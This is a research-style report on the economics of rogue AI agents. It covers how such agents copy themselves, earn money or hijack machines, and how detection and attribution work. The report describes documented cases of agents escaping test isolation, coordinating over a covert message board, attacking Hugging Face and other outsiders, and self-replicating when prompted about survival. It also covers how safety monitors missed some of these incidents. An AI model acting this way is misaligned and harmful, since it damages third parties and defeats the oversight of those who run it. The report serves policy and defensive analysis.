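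Many estimates of cybercrime losses start from surveys, and *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why these estimates tend to be too high. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how much they lost to cybercrime, and one claims $50,000. That answer alone adds $50 to the average loss per person, which becomes $10 billion when multiplied by a population of 200 million. If the person exaggerated, misremembered or typed an extra zero, most of the estimated $10 billion in losses did not happen.

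Underreporting can't make up for exaggerated losses, because nobody can report a loss below zero. An invented loss of $50,000 would be canceled out only if someone else forgot a real loss of that size, which few people do. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, analysts threw out the answers of two of the roughly 5,000 people surveyed. Keeping them would have tripled the national estimate, adding $37 billion.

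Even a large, representative sample doesn't solve the problem either. A small number of victims suffer most of the losses, so the survey may include only one or two of them, or none. And since few people are victims in any given year, those who lie or misunderstand the question can easily outnumber those who really lost money. Florêncio and Herley argue that no sample size will help in that case.

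The FBI adds up complaints rather than extrapolating from a sample, so its figures avoid the multiplication. They still include unverified claims, and multiplying them by seven multiplies the errors too. Companies' own figures are not much more reliable. Clayton notes that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first estimated its losses from a malware outbreak at $255 million and later cut this to $84 million.

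Estimates of *h*, the yearly harm per rogue agent, will probably come from similar surveys and companies. If those estimates are inflated, both prevention and faster takedowns will look like better investments than they are.

### Internet providers and infected customers

The owner of a home computer hijacked by a botnet may not notice that it is sending spam or attacking strangers. The internet provider can find out much more easily because the traffic crosses its network. Anderson and colleagues report that around 80% of infected machines were on internet providers' networks, so providers could in principle have dealt with most of the problem.

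Finnish providers acted on most of the infected machines they detected, but providers in Britain and most other Western countries dealt with only a small fraction. Yet about 6% of British broadband subscribers, or 1.1 million, had a machine in a botnet at some point in 2010. That estimate comes from Michel van Eeten, an economist of internet security at Delft University of Technology who co-wrote the 2012 study and had worked with Dutch providers to compare their infection rates with those of other countries.

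Cleaning up infected computers was affordable. Germany set up a national call centre that told 315,518 people in its first year that their computers were infected. Most of them ran an automatic clean-up tool, and fewer than 1% needed help over the phone. The centre cost about €2 million to set up and run for the year, or a little over €6 for each person it notified. Anderson and colleagues thought that reaching every infected customer in Germany would cost well under €10 million a year, and that Britain could do the same for a similar sum or less.

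For comparison, they estimated that British households were spending $500 million a year on cleaning up infected machines. The criminals earned very little from these infections, since an earlier study had put a botnet owner's income at no more than 50 cents per machine per year. The comparison somewhat overstates the call centre's value, because people who are told about an infection still have to clean it up. But telling them can speed up the clean-up, and it means the machine stops harming others sooner.

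Internet providers seem not to act because they would pay while others benefited. Customer support is the largest cost of dealing with infections, and a customer who gets an unwelcome phone call about malware may well blame the provider. Most of the people who would have received the spam are customers of other providers. A shared call centre takes some of the support cost off each provider, which may be why the German scheme could reach so many people, although it still reached only about a quarter of those infected.

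Compute providers face the same problem when a customer's agent attacks outsiders.

### Small firms and unsettled liability

Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks. Criminals prefer rich targets, but those targets can afford the best defences, and AI has made slow defences more dangerous. She writes that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A small company that updates its software once a month is therefore no longer updating it often enough.

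Unequal access to AI may widen the gap between large and small firms. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, so the company at first allowed only about 50 organisations to use it, and later about 200. Most were large companies that run critical services. Restricting a dangerous model is a form of prevention because it keeps the model from criminals, but it also stops small firms from using it to find their own weaknesses. Surnow suggests that AI companies or a trusted third party could scan smaller firms' systems without handing over the model.

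She bases her forecast on who has access to good defences and offers no loss figures by size of firm. It is still plausible, because a $5 million incident that a multinational can absorb could bankrupt a company with 50 employees.

The law also affects who pays. In the United States, according to Surnow, authorities usually pursue the attacked company for failing to protect its customers. The credit company Equifax paid $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements after a data breach, and a court ordered it to spend at least $1 billion on better security. Such liability gives companies that hold personal data a strong reason to protect it, but does much less to improve the software they buy. SolarWinds, for instance, escaped liability for a 2020 attack that spread to its customers through its software.

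AI developers' liability was even less clear in August 2026. Lawsuits against OpenAI were still under way, and Anthropic had faced no penalty for the 2025 spying campaign in which hackers used Claude. Surnow compares developers to gun makers, whom American law mostly shields from liability for shootings unless they knowingly break the rules on sales. By that analogy, a developer's liability would depend on rules about who may use its models, and the United States had no settled rules on this.

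The proposed SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This would fit a case like the Hugging Face break-in well, because the developer could have prevented it and an outsider suffered the harm. It is less clear how the clause would apply to criminals' agents, which do what their operators intend even if the developer never intended it. The limit Shavell identified would also apply, since a developer can't pay more than it owns. In early December the bill was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

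### Insurance

Insurers could give companies a reason to prevent incidents by charging careless companies higher premiums. To set those premiums, they need to estimate how likely an incident is and how much it would cost, but they have little past experience with AI agents. Jackson compares the situation to the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when many people worried that insurers would stop covering terrorism because they couldn't predict the type or scale of future attacks. He expects standard insurance to have similar trouble with AI, and suggests that independent testing of AI systems could give insurers a basis for their prices.

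Even a company's insurance may not cover an unfamiliar kind of loss. NotPetya, a destructive computer worm that state hackers released in 2017, spread to companies worldwide. The food company Mondelez claimed $100 million from its insurer, Zurich. Clayton reported in 2019 that Zurich had refused to pay, partly because the policy excluded acts of war and partly because it covered property and not cyberattacks.

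Rogue agents could easily lead to similar disputes, because it can be hard to establish who or what caused an attack. Hugging Face called the police before anyone knew that no human was behind the attack on it. If a policy covers crime but excludes software faults, or the reverse, the victim may not know whether it is covered until the attack has been investigated.

### Why cheap prevention may not happen

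The internet providers' problem was that most of the benefit went to other people. Prevention can also fail among companies that would all gain from it. Jackson says researchers worried about infrastructure after September 11 because companies might not pay for protection if they expected to be hit anyway through a less careful partner. He thinks connected AI systems could have the same weakness.

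Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies connect their computer systems. Each runs AI agents that have a 20% chance per year of causing a serious incident, which would spread to the other company. An incident costs each company $10 million, and a second one in the same year does no further damage. A company can make its own agents safe for $1.8 million a year.

If one company has already paid for protection, the other should too, because spending $1.8 million removes a 20% chance of losing $10 million, which is an average loss of $2 million. If neither has paid, the chance that at least one of them has an incident is 36%, which costs each company an average of $3.6 million a year. A company that pays for protection alone still faces the 20% risk from its partner, so its expected loss falls by only $1.6 million, less than the protection costs.

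Each company therefore does best by copying the other. If both paid for protection, each would spend $1.8 million a year and lose nothing, but if both start out unprotected, neither gains by going first. A contract between them or a rule that applies to both could solve this. With thousands of connected companies, an agreement is much harder to reach, which is one reason Jackson thinks regional or national governments may have to lead.

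The example leaves out the others an incident harms. Jackson cites the CrowdStrike incident, a case from ordinary software in which one security company's error caused widespread disruption among its customers and beyond. Such external costs would remain even if the two companies reached an agreement.

### AI incidents as a lasting cost

Jackson treats damage from AI incidents as a continuing cost of using AI, much as cybercrime is a continuing cost of using the internet. He describes four possible futures. In the best, incidents are occasional and mostly local, so AI's benefits far exceed their cost. In the second, incidents are larger or more frequent and cancel most of AI's benefits. In the third, they cost slightly more than the benefits are worth, and in the worst they cost far more but don't destroy humanity.

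These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and Jackson gives no probabilities. He assumes that AI brings large benefits in all four and varies only the costs. Besides harm from rogue agents, those costs include accidents, misuse by criminals and unrest over lost jobs. He adds up benefits and costs for the whole world, setting aside who gains and who loses. A future could therefore count as a net benefit even if AI companies and their customers received most of the gains while hospitals and small firms paid for most of the incidents.

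He then asks what would happen if one country or company got advanced AI first and another got it later but had 5% lower incident costs. He assumes that these costs stay constant. If costs are slightly below the benefits, the latecomer eventually overtakes the leader. If they are slightly above, the leader loses money every year while the latecomer makes a small gain.

Even a difference this small can matter. If AI brings each of them $100 billion a year and incidents cost the leader $95 billion, the leader keeps $5 billion a year. The latecomer's incidents cost 5% less, or $90.25 billion, so it keeps $9.75 billion, nearly twice as much. If it started five years later, its cumulative gains would catch up with the leader's about ten years after the leader began. The saving could come from prevention or faster suppression, since this calculation depends only on the total cost of incidents.

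The result depends heavily on costs being close to benefits. If incidents cost the leader $20 billion a year instead of $95 billion, the leader would keep $80 billion and the latecomer $81 billion. The latecomer would then need about 400 years to catch up. Cutting incident costs would still be worth $1 billion a year to the latecomer, but it would have little effect on who gains more overall.

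## How fast rogue agents can earn money and copy themselves

In the invented example, each running agent made two copies a year. In laboratory tests in 2026, agents copied themselves in about an hour when they could reach a suitable, undefended machine. The real growth rate, *g*, therefore depends mostly on how often an agent can find such a machine or afford to rent one.

### What an agent needs to copy itself

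A self-copying agent needs a model's weights, a scaffold, and a machine with enough memory to run them. It also needs a way to keep using the machine, either by paying rent or by running without the owner's knowledge.

An agent that runs on an open-weight model can easily obtain the weights by copying its own files or downloading them from a public site. An agent that runs on a closed model such as Claude can't, because the developer keeps the weights. Any model it installs elsewhere is therefore a different one. It could try to train its own replacement, but Hintze (2026) found in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that this works only for small models and remains technically and economically infeasible for large ones.

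Agents don't need a specialized scaffold to copy themselves either. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose scaffolds that anyone can download, without adapting them to the task.

Suitable machines are much harder to find. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied takes up about 119 GB and runs on two H100s, high-end Nvidia graphics processors. The smaller ones need a single A100, an older chip. Few internet-facing servers have such hardware, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that an agent can also break into.

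### Tests of copying

Early tests covered only parts of the process. RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, measured four groups of skills separately: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing a model on new hardware and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of passing within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would meet that standard, and a real agent would have to use all the skills in sequence.

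Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested whether an agent could copy itself when given direct access to the target machine. A model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews both studies and finds that they support opposite conclusions. No agent in either study kept copying itself without human help while also having to acquire resources and avoid detection.

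In a May 2026 study, Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade ran more than 1,000 trials in which they told an AI agent to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. Leaving out the trials in which the model refused, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although it was copying a Qwen model rather than itself. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6%.

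Leaving out refusals raises some of these figures a lot. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse, but in 7% of all its runs against the same target. The higher figure is the better guide to what a criminal could do, because further training can remove an open model's refusals.

In one run, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. A single success doesn't show how often such a chain would work. In a separate test where the agent also had to launch its own successor, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in two of 32 runs.

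In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when every copy of a worm keeps spreading. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next. Older worms rely on a fixed list of software flaws, but this one used an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The researchers released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for a week each time. On average, it spread to 20.4 machines.

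Only five of the 33 machines counted as having graphics processors. Copies on the others sent requests to a model running elsewhere, so one machine with graphics processors could support several copies on machines without them. This makes hardware less of a constraint than it was in Palisade's test. However, Guan and colleagues ran all the models on a shared pool of processors to save equipment, which may have made the worm look faster than it would be in practice. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in installing its own model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

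The difficult step differed between the two studies. In Palisade's test, Claude Opus 4 broke into the server every time but rarely got a copy running. The worm broke in on 44% of attempts, but once in, it copied itself 88% of the time, because Guan and colleagues had built tools for that step. Copying may therefore stop being difficult once somebody solves it and shares the solution.

An Anthropic test in October 2026 supports the same conclusion. Agents that received notes from earlier generations set up a model successfully up to 84% of the time, compared with 45% without the notes, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

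### Cheap household devices

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

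They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*). The model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or about 34,000 a day. Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target. If an agent needed 300 calls of 500 tokens each, the TV boxes would take four and a half days to attack one target. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to take days to double.

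In another test, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, had to spread a small model through a network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials. Critics objected to calling this self-replication, and the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarizes their main complaints. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had set them up to succeed.

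Kurtzer's objection to this test is reasonable, because GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and copied a different model, and each device had an open port that required no login. Zhou and Freeman accept that these conditions make their result an upper bound. The objection applies less to Palisade's chain, in which each copy attacked the next server using its own weights, although in that test, too, a human had told the first agent what to do.

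### Copying without instructions

A criminal can tell an agent to copy itself, but if an agent escapes its operator's limits, it matters whether it would copy itself without being told.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, put 21 models in charge of an online service, with ten trials per model in each setting. In one setting, demand surged and adding copies of the model was a sensible response, so they counted how often each model made more copies than the task required. More than half showed a marked tendency to do this. Qwen-2.5-72b made too many copies in every trial, for a total of 66, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did and made 20 in total. Both completed the task every time.

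When Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself entirely, but Claude Sonnet 4 and one version of Qwen3-32b still made copies in at least 90% of trials.

These agents already had access to the machines, and copying took one standard command. The surplus copies also stayed on the operator's cluster, where the operator could delete them. Behaviour like this would raise a company's computing bill long before it added many rogue agents outside the company's control.

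Models can come closer to escaping when a prompt mentions survival. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study by Pan and colleagues in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Models seem to do this rarely without such prompts. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

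### Scarce and defended targets

No one tried to stop the agent in any of these tests. Palisade's servers had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and each had one flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. Guan and colleagues made every machine on their network vulnerable and let every machine reach every other, which they describe as a worst case. Companies usually divide their networks to prevent this kind of spread.

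Finding targets was also much easier than it would be elsewhere. Air and colleagues named the server in the prompt, and Guan and colleagues' worm had to search only a local network of 33 machines. On the open internet, an agent would spend much of its time on machines that are too small or too well protected. A rough formula for its growth rate is

*g* = machines tried per year × share that are suitable and vulnerable × chance of success

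In the tests, that share was 100%, but nobody has measured it outside the tests. If one machine in 1,000 were both vulnerable and powerful enough, an agent that tried 20 machines a day and succeeded with a third of the suitable ones would make about 2.4 copies a year. If the share were one in 100, *g* would be about 24.

### Paying rent

An agent that rents its machine doesn't need to break in anywhere, but it has to earn a living. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out how this could work. The agent sells something online and receives payment in cryptocurrency, which it can hold without a bank account because control depends on a secret key and not on a verified identity. It uses the money to pay for its model and its server, and it breaks even when

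expected income ≥ model + tools + server + transaction fees + failed attempts

Once a rogue agent has saved enough money, it rents another server and starts a copy of itself there. Some cloud services and sellers of model access already take cryptocurrency, although identity checks could block these purchases.

Income is the weak point. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. Air and colleagues put the rent of an A100 at $1–2 an hour and of two H100s at $5–8. If the agent had paid for its own hardware and nothing else, it would have ended the week as follows:

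| Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per week | Left from $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100, low price | $1 | $168 | $32 |
| One A100, high price | $2 | $336 | −$136 |
| Two H100s, low price | $5 | $840 | −$640 |
| Two H100s, high price | $8 | $1,344 | −$1,144 |
| Hijacked machine | $0 | $0 | $200 |

The blogging agent would have survived only on the cheapest hardware. This is also a single case covering one week, and people are more likely to report agents that made money than agents that didn't.

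On a benchmark of real freelance projects, Qu and colleagues report, the success rate of leading agents was as low as 2.5%. But low running costs can make up for many failures. If an agent costs $1 an hour to run and finishes one job in 40, it breaks even on jobs that pay $40 for each hour it spends on them. A client might well pay $400 for something that takes an agent ten hours. However, a freelance site would probably ban an account that failed 39 clients out of 40. Later agents should do better, since the 2.5% figure dates from 2025 and Air and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months.

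An agent that breaks even can stay alive but can't multiply. Its growth rate depends on what is left over:

*g* = (yearly income − yearly running cost) / cost of starting a copy

With $32 left each week, the blogging agent would save about $1,660 a year. That would pay for about ten copies a year if starting each one took a week's rent in advance, or 2.3 if it took a month's rent. Every copy would have to earn as much as the original, which is doubtful because thousands of agents posting similar articles would compete for the same readers.

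Copies can also share money. Qu and colleagues expect that people who build such agents will at first share a wallet with them, because that is how the builders get paid. A shared wallet makes the whole group easier to stop, because the builder, or police who obtained the key, could cut off its funds.

An operator with reasons besides profit to run an agent doesn't need it to break even. Renting two H100s would cost at most $70,000 a year, a small expense for a spy agency.

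### Income from scams

Fraud earns much more than blogging. In the FBI's figures for 2025, the average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was almost $40,000, enough to rent an A100 for roughly two to five years. A $500 scam would cover the rent for a week and a half to three weeks. An agent that could find a victim every week, collect the money and keep it could pay for many copies.

But those losses don't measure what an agent can earn alone, because people did much of the work in most of these schemes. A few very large losses also pull up the average, which leaves out attempts that earned nothing. Collecting the money may be the hardest part for an agent without a human partner, because banks can freeze a suspicious transfer and victims may need help buying cryptocurrency.

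If a human partner handles the money, that person will want most of it. The agent then resembles an employee of an ordinary criminal business, and the number of copies depends on how many the partner finds profitable.

### Running on hijacked machines

A rogue agent pays no rent on a hijacked machine, so almost any income is enough to break even. Starting a copy costs nothing either, so the supply of vulnerable machines, rather than money, limits growth. Guan and colleagues argue that this shifts the economics in the attacker's favour, because each new infection is free while defenders have to pay to protect or clean up every machine. The owner of a hijacked machine pays for the electricity and loses the computing time.

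Free hardware isn't necessarily worth much. Stanciuc mentions Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes. According to Anthropic's researchers, a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s. Renting 40 H100s at the prices Air and colleagues give would cost $0.9–1.4 million a year, or 44 to 70 cents per device in the botnet. An earlier study put the most a botnet's owner could earn at a similar 50 cents per machine a year.

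A criminal who only wanted computing power would therefore do better to rent it or hijack servers. Household devices are more attractive to an agent that has to survive, because there are millions of them and their owners rarely check on them.

### From test results to growth rates

Each test or calculation can be expressed as a value of *g*. An agent that made a copy every 54 minutes, as in Palisade's chain, would make about 9,800 a year. Guan and colleagues' worm grew from one agent to about 21 in a week, which implies a *g* of 160 a year. For the TV boxes, the table assumes that the number of copies doubles every three days. The last column gives the average life at which *g*/*r* equals 1. Defenders have to remove agents faster than this to stop the population from growing.

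| Case | Copies per agent per year | Average life at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chain of three copies | 9,800 | 54 minutes |
| Guan and colleagues' worm | 160 | 2.3 days |
| TV boxes, doubling every three days | 84 | 4.3 days |
| Rented A100, a week's rent in advance | 10 | 5 weeks |
| Hijacked servers, one in 1,000 suitable | 2.4 | 5 months |
| Rented A100, a month's rent in advance | 2.3 | 5 months |

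The top three rows hold only if agents never run short of easy targets. On the worm's small network, easy targets ran short within days. The number of infected machines rose by about three a day at first and then more slowly, whereas with a constant *g* the rise would have kept accelerating. The copies were all attacking the same 33 machines, and those still uninfected were the hardest to break into. The bottom three rows are based on one blogging agent and an invented share of vulnerable servers, so they are more useful for showing how scarcity limits growth than for predicting its speed.

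A worm that had to reason about each target would still be slow compared with older malware. WannaCry, which used a fixed attack, hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, while Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. But patching a single flaw was enough to protect a machine from WannaCry, whereas the AI worm could try a different attack. It also exploited flaws that became public after its model's training ended.

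The share of suitable machines could rise quickly. Zhou and Freeman estimate that, if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on the copying test by the end of 2026. An agent that could run well enough on household devices would no longer have to look for the few poorly protected servers with graphics processors. If that raised the share of suitable machines from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the agent in the example would make 48 copies a year instead of 2.4, assuming it could still try 20 machines a day on the slower hardware.

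## Finding a misbehaving agent: time, false alarms and cost

The removal rate depends heavily on detection, because the time before an agent is removed includes all the time when nobody knows it is there. Closing an account or stopping a test may take only minutes once someone has decided to do it.

Finding an agent takes four steps. Its activity has to leave a signal, such as an odd entry in a log. Software or a person has to notice the signal and raise an alert. Someone then has to judge what the alert means and whether to act on it. Defenders also have to attribute the activity, which means tracing it to the agent's operator or the machine it runs on. Otherwise, they can only block the agent in one place after another.

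### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended the agents to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' transcripts for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of these exchanged messages through an internal server for software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

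According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company had received warnings for weeks. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

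On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked the server out. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and within a day agents were back on the internet.

On June 27, responders received the alert and understood roughly what the agents were doing, but they misjudged how serious it was, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which is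 plausible, but somebody would still have had to act on the alert.

Hugging Face had plenty of signals too. It recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from July 9 to July 13, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported, and failed attempts can expose an intruder before it does much harm. But Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the security training company SANS, explains in an account SANS published that the early probes individually looked too minor for anyone to escalate.

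The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday, July 11, and their last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, about two and a half days later. They went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, says that several security tools detected parts of the attack, but nobody connected the alerts or raised their priority in time. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts eventually connected them.

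The security team then cut off the agents' access, but it didn't know whose agents they were. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI discovered partly by luck that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On July 19 its security tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

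Attribution came on July 20, nine days after the break-in and a week after Hugging Face stopped it. The delay may have allowed further damage. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This might not have happened if OpenAI had stopped the tests when Hugging Face announced the attack.

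Each company held evidence that the other needed. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, note that no federal rule requires American developers to report incidents involving internal models, and that this one probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws. They recommend a common format for alerts about agents, and lasting identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. A common format could have helped in this incident. Identifiers would help less against criminals, who would want to remove them.

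### What the response cost

Stopping the agents was relatively easy. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six software environments that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also blocked all runs of ExploitGym, and by July 25 the company had stopped all work with the research model that drove most of the attack.

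Cleaning up took much longer. Both companies replaced credentials and rebuilt servers. Lee writes that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell stray test code from rootkits, hidden software that intruders use to keep control of a machine. It also hired outside forensic specialists. OpenAI brought in lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike, and invited METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour.

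The largest cost with a published estimate is OpenAI's search through its own records. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported in Fortune that by early August the company had used 3 million GPU hours to scan more than 7 billion logs. Three AI infrastructure experts told her that this computing time was worth $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, and that about $7 million was a safe estimate. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI gave them free. These figures exclude staff time, rebuilding and outside advisers.

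OpenAI may not have paid the $7 million in cash. Forlini notes that it could have taken the processors from its research budget, in which case it gave up some research instead.

Loss of reputation is a separate matter, although the headline of her article combines the two. She expects OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect its share price when it goes public, but gives no figure. Axios reported that by late August OpenAI had also received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and delayed the release of its Astra model. These losses give OpenAI a strong reason to prevent another incident. But much of the loss of reputation probably shouldn't count as a cost to society, because customers who leave OpenAI may go to a competitor.

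The $7 million cost comes to $10,000 for each of the 700 agents that took part, well below the $50,000 per takedown in the earlier invented example. But the cost didn't depend much on the number of agents. If only seven had attacked, OpenAI would still have had to search most of the same logs, partly to establish what the agents had not touched. When one company runs all the agents, it makes more sense to count the cost per incident than per agent, and preventing an incident saves far more than making it somewhat smaller.

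### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims the company managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

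In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) compares all four. In each case the company had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later tested whether two of its existing safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. One, auto mode, checks each action before an agent carries it out. The other, the offline monitor, reads transcripts afterwards.

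| Model | What it did | How it ended | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target | The company's system stopped responding | 55% | Would have caught it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed | The package site removed the package after about an hour | 66% | Would probably have missed it |
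| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | The model recognised that the target was real and stopped | 7% | Would have caught it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine | The model used up its token budget | Not tested | Not tested |

Auto mode would mostly have failed against the internal research model, and the offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5, but running both safeguards would have covered all three cases. This is a modest argument for paying for two imperfect detectors instead of one better one, though Anthropic tested both on incidents it already knew about.

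Anthropic's delay came at an earlier step than OpenAI's. The transcripts recorded what the models had done, including Opus 4.7 writing that its target was a real website, but nobody was reading them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. The incidents were also less noticeable, because each run involved one agent working for between 10 and 34 hours, whereas OpenAI's agents had overloaded a server.

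The quickest detection came from PyPI, the public site where Mythos 5 published its package. PyPI's security software removed the package after about an hour, without anyone knowing that an AI had written it. That was still too slow to prevent harm, because Mythos 5 used credentials from one of the 15 systems, which belonged to a security company, to get into the company's database.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

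Security companies have measured detection times for years, mostly for human intruders. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calls the time between a break-in and its discovery "dwell time". Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, gives a worldwide median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to intruders who hide for long periods in devices at the edge of a network, which often lack standard monitoring. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the report. Victims found 52% of the breaches themselves and learned of 34% from outsiders.

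Hugging Face was quick by this standard, while Anthropic's incidents were discovered very slowly, after three and seven months. But the 14-day figure understates how long intruders stay, because Mandiant can't count breaches that nobody has discovered, and an intruder may remain for some time after discovery.

The growth model also needs the average stay, which a few very long stays can push far above the median. If defenders had the same chance of finding an intruder every day, a median of 14 days would imply an average of about 20 days and a removal rate of roughly 18 a year. That would be fast enough to contain the agents in the earlier examples that rented their machines, which defenders had to remove within five weeks, but far too slow for Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm, where the limit was 2.3 days.

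### When almost every alarm is false

Companies could find rogue agents sooner by investigating anything suspicious, but rogue agents are so rare that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers run 10 million agent sessions a day on a company's systems and that 10 of them are rogue. The company's detector catches 99% of rogue sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, so it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, the checks take about 1,667 hours a day, the work of more than 200 people. At $60 an hour, this costs about $100,000 a day.

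The share of alarms that are real follows from three numbers. If *p* is the share of sessions that are rogue, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the example, about one alarm in 1,000 is real. A reviewer who checks 48 alarms in an eight-hour day would see a real one about once a month, and could easily get into the habit of dismissing alarms.

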